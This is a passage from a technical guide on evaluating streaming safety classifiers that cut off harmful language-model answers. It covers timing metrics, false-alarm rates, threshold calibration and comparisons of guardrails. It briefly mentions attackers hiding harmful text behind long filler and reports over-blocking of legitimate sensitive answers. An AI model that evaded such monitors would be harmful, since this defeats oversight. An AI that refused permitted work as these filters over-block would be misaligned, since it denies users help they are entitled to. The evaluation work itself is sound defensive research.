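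Yu and colleagues' classifier read about the same number of tokens before its first flag on two benchmarks, an estimated 23 on BeaverTails and 22 on WildGuardTest. That was 26.7% of the tokens on BeaverTails but only 4.7% on WildGuardTest, because the harmful answers in WildGuardTest were much longer. The estimates combine these percentages with the average number of tokens that stopping early saved, which was 64 on BeaverTails and 451 on WildGuardTest. Together, these figures imply that the average harmful answer was about 87 tokens long on BeaverTails and 473 on WildGuardTest. The calculation is approximate because averaging the shares of individual answers isn't quite the same as dividing the averages. Across all five of their benchmarks, it gives between 16 and 23 tokens.

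The share of the text read before detection is useful for estimating how much computing time an application saves by stopping early. The number of tokens, preferably counted from the onset of harm, is a better measure of timing.

The measures treat the awkward cases as follows.

| Measure | Premature flag | Miss | Ten-answer example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Det@2 | success | failure | 60% |
| MFDS | improves the score | left out | 3.0 steps |
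| Onset-based detection within 2 | failure, with its own row | failure, with its own row | 70% |
| Exact-hit rate | failure | failure | 30% |
| On-time rate | success | failure | 50% |
| Median delay | left out, with its share alongside | infinite delay | 1 step |
| Mean share read | improves the score | counts as 100% | 37% |

### What counts as a step

All the measures that count steps depend on how the evaluator cuts up the answer. Yu and colleagues' program cuts at commas as well as full stops, which can distort the result. Take this short answer, counting each word and punctuation mark as one token:

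"Sure, here is how to get in. Wait by the side exit, then walk in with the crowd."

| Chunk | Text | Tokens | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sure, | 1–2 | 1 |
| 2 | here is how to get in. | 3–9 | 1 |
| 3 | Wait by the side exit, | 10–15 | 2 |
| 4 | then walk in with the crowd. | 16–22 | 2 |

The harm starts with "Wait", which is the tenth token and falls in the third chunk and the second sentence. Suppose a classifier flags the answer after "exit,". If each step is a chunk, the first flag comes at step 3 and the answer fails Det@2. If each step is a full sentence, the classifier can't flag the answer until the second sentence ends, but the answer then passes Det@2 even though the flag comes seven tokens later.

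Det@1 is especially odd here because it requires the classifier to flag the word "Sure", which it can only do by judging the request. Numbered lists cause a similar problem, since the program treats the full stop in "1." as the end of a chunk and counts the number as a whole step. Colons and line breaks, however, don't end a chunk, so a bulleted list without punctuation can become one very long step.

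At ten tokens per chunk, "two sentences" in Yu and colleagues' results means about 20 tokens. Ordinary sentences are longer. The harmful answers in FineHarm, which a language model split into full sentences, average about 20 words per sentence, or roughly 25 tokens. These averages allow a rough conversion between published limits:

| Limit | Tokens | Chunks | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of Yu and colleagues' chunks | 20 | 2 | 0.8 |
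| Two full sentences | 50 | 5 | 2 |
| 128 tokens | 128 | 13 | 5 |

Yu and colleagues report that their classifier catches 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences, at an average SFPR of 7.4%. The two-sentence limit is stricter than it sounds.

The conversion is good enough only for reading other people's results. In a new evaluation, the program should record the token position of every check so that it can convert each first flag exactly, whatever the chunk lengths.

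Tokens also vary between language models, so a word that is one token for one classifier may be three for another. When Kavumba and colleagues compared classifiers built on different models, they cut every answer at the Qwen models' token boundaries, turned the resulting prefixes back into text and used them as the common steps. Counting characters would also work and would not favour any one model family.

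By default, I'd make one step the interval between the classifier's checks in deployment, and also report the delay in tokens. Token counts allow comparison between token-level and chunk-level classifiers. The number of steps shows how many checks a classifier needed, which helps when deciding how often to run it.

### Answers that end too soon

If an answer has five steps, Det@6 counts a flag on any of them, so it measures recall and not timing. This matters for BeaverTails, where the average harmful answer has about 87 tokens. That is roughly nine chunks of ten tokens, so six chunks cover two thirds of it. To account for this, the evaluator can report how many answers have at most $k$ steps and give Det@k separately for the longer ones.

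Short answers cause a different problem for onset-based detection, because the harm may begin too near the end for the classifier to flag it. If answer J stopped at its onset, step 8, there would be no step 9 and the classifier would miss the harm. The evaluator should still keep such answers, because the user has read the harmful sentence and dropping them would make the results look better than they should. The evaluator should count a missing flag as a miss and state how many answers end before $k$ steps have passed.

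Yu and colleagues' program ignores any text after the last punctuation mark. If an answer ends with a harmful line that has no closing punctuation, an evaluator who used the program unchanged would never show that line to the classifier, and would record a miss caused by the test. Adding a final check on the complete answer prevents this.

### Timing results for two classifiers

Two results from 2025 show how much a timing figure depends on these details.

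The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* tests the streaming version of Qwen3Guard on the 813 plain answers in response_loc. The classifier flags only on the second of two suspect tokens in a row, so an exact hit requires that second token to be inside the marked sentence. The exact-hit rate is nearly 86.0%.

Kavumba and colleagues later ran the same classifier on the same answers and measured on-time rates between 87.9% and 91.0%, depending on the classifier's size and on whether controversial content counted as unsafe. The two measures differ only in how they treat premature flags. If the runs were otherwise alike, 15 to 41 of the 813 answers (about 2% to 5%) had premature flags. A premature flag is possible only when the marked sentence isn't the first, which is true of about 73 answers, so the 86.0% comes almost entirely from answers where the classifier couldn't be premature. The answers with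 premature flags would be between a fifth and just over half of those 73.

The 86.0% has no matching false-alarm rate because response_loc contains no safe answers. A rate from another test can't really replace it, since the rate depends heavily on which safe answers the evaluator chooses. Yu and colleagues measured SFPRs from 3.8% to 15.3% for the 8-billion-parameter version on their five benchmarks.

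The Qwen team also tested 569 answers that include the language model's reasoning. The classifier detected unsafe content "within the first 128 tokens" in about 66.8% of them, but it is unclear where the count begins. If it begins at the start of the reasoning, the figure is a Det@128 with tokens as steps, and some of the remaining 33.2% may still have been harmless at token 128. The result is much worse if the count begins at the marked sentence, because the classifier then missed the harm or took more than 128 tokens (about five sentences) to detect it in about a third of the answers. This result has no false-alarm rate either.

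Li and colleagues report that their Streaming Content Monitor reads 18% of a harmful answer on average before stopping it. It stops about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%. The test set is a tenth of FineHarm, or about 1,280 harmful answers and 1,620 benign ones. The classifier scores each token and flags the answer once four tokens, not necessarily consecutive, have reached the threshold. (Li and colleagues call this rule "Delay-k", but their $k$ is the number of high-scoring tokens, not a limit on how late a flag can come.)

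The average harmful answer in FineHarm has about 416 words in 21 sentences, so 18% is roughly 75 words, or nearly four sentences. Detection at that point is excellent timing if the harm starts in the fourth sentence, but if it starts in the first, the user has already read quite a lot of it. Li and colleagues counted only from the start of the answer, although their sentence labels would have let them measure the delay from the first harmful sentence.

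They don't state which size of the classifier the 18% describes or how they treated misses. The treatment of misses matters little. The largest version missed 2.8% of harmful answers, so if the 18% describes that version and counts misses as fully read, the average for the detected answers would be about 15.6%.

In the main results on the same test set, the three sizes of the classifier wrongly flagged between 2.1% and 3.9% of benign answers under the four-token rule. Li and colleagues don't report these false-alarm rates alongside the timing result, but a reader can pair them with reasonable confidence if the timing test used the same thresholds.

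## Counting false alarms over a whole answer

A safe answer has no onset, so there is no delay to measure. What matters is whether the classifier interrupts the answer at all, and one flag at any step is enough to do that. Yu and colleagues define the streaming false-positive rate to match:

$$\text{SFPR} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S}\mathbf{1}\left[\,d_{j,i} = 1 \text{ for some } i \in \{1,\dots,N_j\}\,\right]$$

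Here $S$ is the set of safe answers, $N_j$ is the number of steps in answer $j$, and $d_{j,i}$ is 1 if the decision rule raises a flag at step $i$.

A test on finished answers looks only at the last step. Suppose a classifier flags 3 of 100 safe answers at their last step, and flags 5 others partway through but would clear them by the end. The last-step rate is 3% and the SFPR is 8%. The SFPR can't be the lower of the two, because the last step is one of the steps it counts. (This holds only if both rates use the same decision rule. A stream that needs two high scores in a row can have a lower rate than a finished-answer test that needs one.)

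Yu and colleagues don't report last-step false-alarm rates, but they do report F1 on complete answers, and that puts a ceiling on them. For a given F1, the number of false alarms is highest when the classifier catches every harmful answer. With $|U|$ harmful answers in the test set, this gives

$$\text{last-step rate} \le \frac{2\,|U|}{|S|}\cdot\frac{1-F_1}{F_1}$$

The table applies this to Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two finished-answer classifiers that Yu and colleagues reran after every chunk. WildGuard comes from the same project as WildGuardTest.

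| Classifier | Test set | Last-step rate, at most | SFPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | XSTest | 3% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | StreamSafe | 8% | 45.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | XSTest | 5% | 15.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | StreamSafe | 14% | 59.4% |

On StreamSafe, then, WildGuard interrupted at least 37% of the safe answers even though it would have passed them when complete. The gap comes partly from running these classifiers on incomplete answers and partly from checking each answer many times.

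### Each check is another chance to err

The effect of the number of checks is easy to calculate in two extreme cases. Suppose that every check on a safe answer has the same chance $a$ of a false flag. If the errors at different steps are independent, the answer gets through all $n$ checks with probability $(1-a)^n$, so

$$\text{SFPR} = 1-(1-a)^n$$

With $a = 0.5\%$, an answer of 16 chunks has a 7.7% chance of a false alarm. If the classifier checks the same answer at each of its 160 tokens, the chance is 55%. To keep the SFPR at 5%, the evaluator would need a per-step rate of 0.32% over 16 steps ($1-0.95^{1/16}$), or about 0.03% over 160.

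In the other extreme case, the errors are fully dependent. The classifier flags the same few answers at every step and never flags the rest, so the SFPR stays at 0.5% no matter how often the classifier runs.

Real classifiers fall somewhere in between, because neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text and a mistake at one step tends to persist at the next. An evaluator who has saved every score can measure how long it persists. Let $m$ be the average number of flagged steps in the safe answers that have at least one. If all the answers have $n$ steps and $a$ is the share of all steps flagged, then

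$$\text{SFPR} = \frac{n\,a}{m}$$

The equation is exact because both sides count the same flags. With 16 steps and $a = 0.5\%$, if errors are independent, $m$ is about 1.04 and the SFPR is 7.7%. If flagged safe answers average four flagged steps, the SFPR is 2%, and if all 16 steps are flagged, it is 0.5%. When answers differ in length, the evaluator replaces $na$ with the average number of flagged steps per safe answer.

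The results from Li and colleagues suggest that a classifier's errors at different tokens of an answer are strongly dependent. Streaming raised the false-alarm rate of their fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter classifier from 6.7% to 36.8%. If each check had an independent 6.7% chance of a false alarm, seven checks would be enough to exceed 36.8%, but the classifier ran at every token. This comparison is rough because the error rate is probably different early in an answer.

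Medical statisticians were working on the same problem in the 1960s. Suppose researchers test a useless drug and check for a significant effect after each of ten equal batches of patients, at the 5% level each time. With normally distributed measurements, they have about a 19% chance of at least one false positive. Ten tests on separate data would give a 40% chance. The chance is lower with repeated checks because each check includes all the earlier patients, much as each prefix includes all the earlier text.

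The researchers can keep the overall rate at 5% by testing at about the 1.1% level at each look. The formula for independent tests gives 0.5%, which is stricter than they need. Similarly, 0.32% per step is stricter than necessary for a classifier whose errors persist, so it is better to set the threshold from the measured SFPR than from a per-step target.

### Longer answers and other ways to count

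Longer answers give a classifier more chances to err. In the next table, each step is ten tokens, and at each step 0.3% of the safe answers still running get their first false flag.

| Answer length | Steps | SFPR | First false flags per 1,000 tokens checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 5 | 1.5% | 0.3 |
| 160 tokens | 16 | 4.7% | 0.3 |
| 400 tokens | 40 | 11.3% | 0.3 |
| 1,600 tokens | 160 | 38.2% | 0.3 |

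The classifier is equally reliable in every row, but its SFPR ranges from 1.5% to 38.2%. A rate measured on short answers therefore poorly predicts the rate for an application that writes long ones. In practice, the chance of a first flag also varies with the position in the answer. If the user's request triggers most false alarms, they come in the first few tokens, and the answer's length affects the SFPR less.

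Counting false alarms per thousand tokens makes it easier to compare test sets with different answer lengths. The evaluator should count each interrupted answer once and count its tokens only up to the first flag, because the application would have stopped there.

A per-step rate, the share of all checks that raise a flag, is less useful. A rate of 0.5% can make a classifier look very accurate, but it could mean that users lose one answer in 13 or one in 200. If an answer stays flagged for 40 tokens, the per-step rate also counts it 40 times, although the user loses it only once.

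The SFPR should be the main figure, because the user loses the rest of the answer when it is interrupted. The evaluator can report the SFPR separately for short, medium and long answers, alongside the false-alarm rate per thousand tokens.

Very long answers may need a separate test. Lenin and colleagues trained their classifier on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, they score one window from the start and another from the end, and take the higher score wherever the two overlap. This prevents an attacker from hiding harmful text behind long filler, but it also gives every token in the overlap two chances to cause a false alarm.

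### Which safe answers to test

The SFPR also depends on which safe answers the evaluator collects. Yu and colleagues ran the same classifiers on five test sets. One of them, Safe-RLHF, consists of questions and answers with human safety labels.

| Classifier | XSTest | WildGuardTest | BeaverTails | Safe-RLHF | StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.7% | 16.3% | 24.6% | 29.3% | 7.4% |
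| Llama Guard 3 | 15.2% | 14.8% | 9.9% | 15.2% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, finished-answer | 5.2% | 7.9% | 14.0% | 20.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 3.8% | 4.0% | 10.8% | 15.3% | 12.6% |

Of these four, GPT-5.5 has the most false alarms on BeaverTails and the fewest on StreamSafe, and the reverse is true of Llama Guard 3. Someone choosing a classifier from one column could pick the worst one for another kind of traffic. Lenin and colleagues found a similar spread across datasets for a single classifier under one decision rule, from no false alarms on HarmBench, a set of answers to harmful requests, to 27.0% on Aegis 2.0.

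A good test set needs four kinds of safe answers, with a separate SFPR for each.

Ordinary answers come first because they make up most of what a typical chatbot writes. False alarms on these answers often come from single words. Lenin and colleagues give the examples of "coke" meaning the drink, "shoot" in photography, and "kill the lights". These errors are rare, so the evaluator needs many answers to detect them. If a classifier flags none of 1,000 ordinary answers, its true SFPR could still be as high as 0.3%.

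Sensitive but legitimate answers use the same vocabulary as harmful ones. A nurse may ask about overdose thresholds, and a security engineer may ask how an attack works to fix the weakness. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen et al., 2026) gives the example of a classifier that stops an answer about preventing an overdose at the word "overdose".

They measured this kind of over-blocking on four benchmarks of harmless requests that sound dangerous. GPT-4o wrote the answers, a safety classifier checked them, and GPT-5 judged whether the user got an answer or a refusal. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, left the user with a refusal in 28.4% of cases. The version of the same size that checks finished answers did so in 17.1%, and the 8-billion-parameter streaming version in 11.4%. On the hardest benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard-1K, the smallest streaming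 version's refusal rate was 49.9%.

The gap between 28.4% and 17.1% is consistent with partial text causing extra false alarms, but the streaming and finished-answer versions are separately trained models, so differences in training could also contribute. The rates also aren't SFPRs, because GPT-5 also counts cases where GPT-4o itself avoided the question, even if the classifier flagged nothing. The gap was much smaller when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers, at 19.4% against 15.7%.

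Refusals of harmful requests are safe answers, but they often repeat what the user asked for, and a classifier that relies too heavily on the request will flag them. Wang and colleagues removed uninformative refusals before scoring. This makes sense for measuring how much help users lose, but it leaves this error untested. A false alarm on a refusal also harms the user less, since the application replaces one refusal with another. Scoring refusals together with other answers can therefore hide a high false-alarm rate in one group. If a classifier flags 1% of refusals and 20% of sensitive answers, a test set with equal numbers of each gives an SFPR of 10.5%.

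The safe text that is hardest to classify may be the reasoning a model writes before refusing a harmful request. Some language models write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before their answer, and this may discuss the harm at length. Lenin and colleagues left such text out of both training and testing because it differs so much from ordinary answers. StreamSafe includes it, but the program that cuts StreamSafe into chunks deletes the markers between the reasoning and the answer, so the classifier receives both as one continuous text. This may help explain the 45.4% for finished-answer Qwen3Guard, although StreamSafe differs from the other sets in other ways too.

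Reasoning that contains a usable method is harmful under the explicit-harm definition even if it ends in a refusal, and it doesn't belong in the safe group when users can read it. The evaluator should decide which reasoning counts as safe before running any classifier.

Some "safe" labels are wrong, so a correct flag on a mislabelled answer counts as a false alarm. The evaluator can find these errors by reading the flagged answers, which is manageable because an SFPR of 8% on 1,000 answers leaves only 80 to check. When comparing classifiers, the evaluator should check the flags from all of them, because correcting only the labels of answers that one classifier flagged would give it an advantage.

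### Rules that suppress isolated spikes

With a single threshold, every brief spike in the score becomes a false alarm. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses a two-token rule, called debouncing, to filter out one-token spikes.

If errors were independent, with a 0.5% error rate per token, the rule would cut the chance of a false alarm over 160 tokens from 55% to about 0.4%. If false flags typically last ten tokens, however, the rule removes almost none of them. The average length $m$ of a false flag therefore gives an early indication of whether such a rule is worth having, but the whole distribution is a better guide because a few long flags can raise the average.

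With $p_t$ as the score at token $t$, the two-part rule from Lenin and colleagues flags the answer at the first token where

$$p_t \ge 0.975 \quad\text{or}\quad \min(p_{t-1},\,p_t) \ge 0.70$$

The first condition lets a single very high score trigger a flag, which matters for very short answers. If someone asks whether a dangerous dose is safe and the language model answers "Yes", there may be no second token to confirm the flag. The second condition catches sustained, moderate evidence, as when an answer gradually becomes harmful.

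The program can also smooth the scores by averaging the last few and comparing the average with the threshold. The table shows the token at which each rule flags each of five invented answers. The smoothing rule cannot flag an answer until there are three scores.

| Scores | Answer | One ≥ 0.70 | Two in a row ≥ 0.70 | Two-part rule | Three in a row ≥ 0.675 | Mean of three ≥ 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
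| 0.10, 0.20, 0.85, 0.20, 0.10 | safe | 3 | never | never | never | never |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.98, 0.20, 0.10 | safe | 3 | never | 3 | never | never |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | harmful from token 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | harmful, one token | 1 | never | 1 | never | never |
| 0.85, 0.90 | harmful, two tokens | 1 | 2 | 2 | never | never |

The two-part rule catches both short harmful answers, but it also interrupts a safe answer because of the 0.98 spike. It can also miss a harmful one-token answer that scores below 0.975.

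Lenin and colleagues required every candidate rule for their English classifier to be able to flag harmful answers of one to three tokens. They point out that rules based on long runs or averages can score well on benchmarks even if they can't flag very short answers, because few benchmarks contain many such answers. But their multilingual version requires three tokens in a row to score 0.675 or above, so it can't flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens.

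Requiring two high scores in a row delays the flag by at least one step, which is one token for Qwen3Guard but about ten tokens for a classifier that runs after every chunk. In Yu and colleagues' system, which shows each chunk as soon as it passes, the user would read the first harmful chunk before the second one confirmed the flag. The delay grows if the scores fluctuate, and scores that alternate between 0.9 and 0.4 never trigger the rule at a threshold of 0.70.

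Smoothing can take even longer to detect harm. One common version sets the running score to 30% of the new score plus 70% of the old running score. A lone spike to 1.0 then raises the running score from 0 to only 0.3. But if the classifier's score jumps from 0 to 0.9 and stays there, the running score passes 0.70 only at the fifth harmful token, so an answer whose harmful part lasts four tokens is not flagged.

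When the streaming classifier in Wang and colleagues' FreoStream flags a token, a copy of the model trained to reason predicts how the answer will continue and judges it again. The application blocks the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. The second check accounts for nearly all of FreoStream's improvement on sensitive requests. On GPT-4o's answers, the refusal rate is 7.2% with the second check and 28.7% without it. The share of attacks that succeed barely changes, at 12.5% with it and 12.0% without it.

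However, the language model keeps writing while the second check runs, and that check can use up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Wang and colleagues measure the total running time, which doesn't show how much harmful text reaches the user before the block. For a system like this, any timing measure should treat the confirmed block as the first flag, because the initial suspicion doesn't stop the output.

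For each score-based rule, the evaluator should compute the SFPR and the median delay from the saved scores. The evaluator should also test each rule separately on harmful answers of one to three tokens. If a rule can't flag answers this short, an ordinary test set may contain too few of them to show it.

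## Comparing classifiers at the same false-alarm rate

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it catch more harmful answers sooner, but it also interrupts more safe ones. Each combination of threshold and decision rule gives an operating point, which is a detection rate paired with an SFPR. If two classifiers run at different SFPRs, the one that catches more harm may just have the lower threshold.

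### Results at default settings

Yu and colleagues compared their classifier, SentGuard, with seven others, using each classifier's default decision. These are the results on three of their five benchmarks.

| Classifier | BeaverTails: Det@2 | SFPR | Safe-RLHF: Det@2 | SFPR | WildGuardTest: Det@2 | SFPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 83.5% | 7.9% | 98.3% | 15.2% | 88.7% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, finished-answer | 79.8% | 14.0% | 95.0% | 20.2% | 71.5% | 7.9% |
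| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 76.6% | 10.8% | 92.0% | 15.3% | 52.8% | 4.0% |
| WildGuard | 82.5% | 23.8% | 95.1% | 26.0% | 71.5% | 11.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58.6% | 9.9% | 85.1% | 15.2% | 63.0% | 14.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.4% | 6.4% | 78.2% | 12.3% | 41.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 24.6% | 93.5% | 29.3% | 39.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.7% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 10.5% | 29.4% | 6.5% |

On BeaverTails, SentGuard catches slightly more harmful answers than WildGuard and interrupts a third as many safe ones, so it is better on both measures. The two versions of Qwen3Guard are harder to compare. On the same benchmark, the finished-answer version catches three percentage points more of the harmful answers but also interrupts three points more of the safe ones, 14% in total. The table doesn't show how many harmful answers the streaming version would catch if its threshold were lowered until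 it also interrupted 14% of safe answers.

Llama Guard 4 also has a lower SFPR than SentGuard on BeaverTails, but here a simple calculation shows that SentGuard can match that SFPR and still have a higher Det@2. Suppose an application ran SentGuard on a random 80% of answers and let the rest through unchecked. Both of SentGuard's rates would fall by about a fifth, to an SFPR of 6.4% and a Det@2 of 67%, which is still well above Llama Guard 4's 56%. In practice, an application would raise SentGuard's threshold instead, because that normally reduces detection less.

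The same calculation puts SentGuard ahead of streaming Qwen3Guard on WildGuardTest, by 79% to 53% at an SFPR of 4.0%. It doesn't settle the comparison with Gemini 3.5 Flash on Safe-RLHF, where SentGuard would drop to 68% and Gemini catches 74%. Ignoring sampling error, this is the only one of SentGuard's 21 comparisons in the table that remains unsettled.

A ranking at one value of $k$ may not hold at another. On BeaverTails, finished-answer Qwen3Guard beats GPT-5.5 on both detection and SFPR when $k = 2$. By the sixth step, GPT-5.5 has caught 92.8% of the harmful answers and Qwen3Guard 91.5%, but GPT-5.5 still has the higher SFPR.

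SentGuard's reported averages, 90.5% of harmful answers caught within two sentences and an SFPR of 7.41%, are unweighted means over the five benchmarks, so the 78 harmful answers in XSTest count as much as the 1,733 in BeaverTails. SentGuard's detection rate and SFPR are both highest on Safe-RLHF. An application with traffic similar to Safe-RLHF would interrupt about twice as many safe answers as it would at the mean SFPR of 7.41%.

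Giving every classifier the same threshold wouldn't make the comparison fair either, because their SFPRs could still be very different. *ADTGuard* compares versions of one classifier that differ only in their training targets, all with a threshold of 0.5, on 533 harmful and 467 safe answers. The version trained with the whole answer's label on every token caught 98.1% of the harmful answers and interrupted 29.3% of the safe ones. Another version, whose targets gradually shifted towards the classifier's own estimate of where the risk rises, caught 94.2% and interrupted 8.1%.

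Yu and colleagues also trained a version of SentGuard on complete answers only. On WildGuardTest, adding partial answers to the training data raised Det@2 from 61.3% to 88.7% and Det@4 from 70.8% to 92.6%. They cite the persistence of the gains at later steps as evidence that this is "not a mere threshold shift", but lowering a threshold can also raise Det@k at every $k$. Comparing the two versions' SFPRs could settle the question, but the table for this experiment doesn't include them.

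The main results give an SFPR of 4.5% for the version trained with partial answers. If that version ran on a random 69% of answers, its SFPR would fall to 3.1% and its Det@2 would be 61.3%, the same as for the version trained on complete answers. So the claim holds if the version trained on complete answers has an SFPR above 3.1%. That seems likely, because classifiers trained on complete answers tend to flag many safe prefixes, but it can't be checked from the published table.

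### Setting the threshold on safe answers

To compare classifiers fairly, the evaluator chooses a false-alarm limit, the highest SFPR to allow, and sets each classifier's threshold to meet it.

1. Collect safe answers that played no part in training the classifier or choosing its decision rule. These are the calibration answers.
2. Run the classifier on every prefix of each calibration answer and save the scores.
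3. For each answer, find the highest threshold at which the decision rule would still flag it. With a single threshold, this is the answer's highest score. With a rule that needs two high scores in a row, it is $\max_t \min(p_{t-1}, p_t)$, the highest level that two neighbouring scores both reach.
4. Sort these values and set the threshold at the quantile that matches the limit.
5. Fix the threshold, then measure detection, delay and SFPR on separate answers.

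Step 3 reduces each answer to a single number, so the evaluator doesn't need to correct for how many times the classifier ran or how strongly its errors depend on each other.

When a rule has two thresholds, the evaluator must also decide whether to adjust one or both. With the two-part rule from Lenin and colleagues, for example, the evaluator could keep the 0.975 threshold for single scores fixed and adjust only the other. The SFPR then can't fall below the share of safe answers with at least one score of 0.975 or more.

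The evaluator also needs a numerical score. SentGuard outputs its verdict in words, but anyone who can run the model can get a score by adding the probabilities it assigns to "uncertain" and "unsafe".

**Choosing the quantile.** Suppose ten calibration answers have these highest scores, and the limit is 20%:

0.04, 0.07, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.38, 0.52, 0.66, 0.91

A threshold of 0.66, the ninth-lowest of the ten scores, keeps the expected SFPR within the limit. The ten scores leave eleven places where a new safe answer's highest score could fall: below all of them, between two neighbours, or above all of them. Before anyone has seen the scores, each place is equally likely. Two of the eleven are above 0.66, so the expected SFPR is 18%. A threshold of 0.52, the eighth-lowest score, flags exactly two of the ten answers, but three of the eleven places are above it, so its expected SFPR is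 27%, over the limit.

With $n$ calibration answers and a limit of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $r$-th smallest of the highest scores, where

$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the classifier flags only scores above it. If $r$ comes out larger than $n$, there are too few calibration answers to set a threshold. A limit of 5% needs at least 19, and a limit of 1% needs at least 99.

Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested this rule on an image generator. Their classifier monitors an image as it forms over 18 steps and tries to detect early whether the finished image will copy a training image. They compared the rule with a common alternative, which gives each step its own threshold and an equal share of the 5% limit.

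The test used two kinds of internal signal. The separate thresholds falsely flagged 2.1% of ordinary images with one signal and 1.7% with the other, less than half the allowed rate. The single threshold came much closer to the limit, at 4.4% and 5.0%. Both methods caught over 99% of the copies. The single threshold caught them at a clearly earlier stage with one signal and at nearly the same stage with the other.

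Separate thresholds also need far more calibration data. With a 5% limit, a single threshold needs at least 19 examples. Separate thresholds need at least 359 for 18 steps, and would need at least 3,199 for a classifier that checks each of 160 tokens.

**The same idea for text.** A system by Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, keeps a language model from choosing tokens that would push the estimated chance of a safe finished answer below a cut-off $c$. They prove that if these estimates were exact, the share of safe answers that ever fall below the cut-off would be at most

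$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\,\middle|\,\text{safe}\right]$$

where $p$ is the chance, before the answer starts, that the language model will answer the request safely. If $p$ is 90% for every request and $c$ is 0.3, the bound is 4.8%. It doesn't depend on the length of the answer, so with a perfect forecaster the SFPR couldn't keep growing as answers get longer. A trained classifier's estimates aren't exact and can break the bound. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the cut-off on held-out safe answers, using the lowest estimate that each answer reaches.

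The rule's guarantee assumes that new safe answers and the calibration answers are exchangeable, meaning that if the two sets were shuffled together, no one could tell from the scores which set an answer came from. The false-alarm limit may no longer hold if the application switches to another language model or attracts different users.

Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only on average over the calibration sets the evaluator could have drawn. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which uses the same method to warn when an AI agent's task is about to fail, states this restriction. An evaluator who draws unusually easy safe answers gets a threshold that is too low. With 100 calibration answers and a 5% limit, the true SFPR will be between 1.6% and 9.9% in 95% of cases. With 1,703 answers, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%.

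Coarse scores can also prevent an evaluator from matching a chosen SFPR. *ConformalGuard* (2026) examines this problem in phishing detection, where language models such as GPT-4o state a probability when asked. Suppose that 3% of safe answers score exactly 0.95 and none score higher. The evaluator can then get an SFPR of 0% or 3%, but nothing in between. *PrefixGuard* handles such ties by moving the threshold to the next number the computer can represent, which keeps the SFPR within the limit but may leave it well below.

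*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* describes an extreme case, a classifier that reasons before it gives a verdict. Because 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, there was almost no room to adjust the threshold. With the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. Such a classifier may look good at its default setting but be useless for an application that needs a low SFPR.

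### Sweeping the threshold

The ranking of classifiers might change with the false-alarm limit. Once the evaluator has saved every score, trying other thresholds takes almost no extra computing time. For each threshold, the evaluator computes the SFPR and the detection within $k$ steps, then plots one against the other, with a separate curve for each value of $k$.

The next example uses five invented harmful answers with five steps each.

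| Answer | Onset | Scores at steps 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.92, 0.95 |
| Q | 2 | 0.20, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 |
| R | 3 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.75, 0.95 |
| S | 3 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |
| T | 4 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.65 |

The example reuses the ten safe answers from above to calculate the SFPR, though a real test would need new ones. The classifier flags any score at or above the threshold. The three middle columns show onset-based detection.

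| Threshold | SFPR | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 | Premature | Det@2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.50 | 30% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 100% |

At an SFPR of 10%, the classifier looks useless if it must flag harm at the onset, but fairly good if the flag can come up to two steps later. At an SFPR of 20%, the choice of $k$ hardly matters.

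Det@2 rises all the way down the table, because a lower threshold can only move a first flag earlier. Onset-based detection rises and then falls, as more of the flags become premature. At a threshold of zero, the classifier would flag every answer at step 1, so Det@2 would be 100%, while onset-based detection would count only answer P. A plot of onset-based detection therefore needs a second line for premature flags, so that readers can tell whether a falling curve means late flags, premature flags or misses.

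To compare two classifiers, the evaluator draws their curves for the same $k$ on the same axes. If one curve is higher across the range of SFPRs acceptable for an application, its classifier is the better choice. If the curves cross within that range, the choice depends on the false-alarm limit. A logarithmic scale for the SFPR helps, because on a linear scale the region below 5% takes up a tiny part of the plot.

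The evaluator can also fix the false-alarm limit and let $k$ vary. With the limit at 5%, Jing and colleagues plot the share of copied images detected at or before each step. For text, such a plot shows how much detection improves if the application can tolerate a longer delay.

### Three classifiers at limits of 5% and 1%

In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) compared three streaming classifiers at the same false-alarm rate. Their own classifier, ToRA, shares most of its weights with the language model that writes the answer. SingProbe is smaller and reads the language model's internal activations. The third is the smallest streaming Qwen3Guard. All three judge every token.

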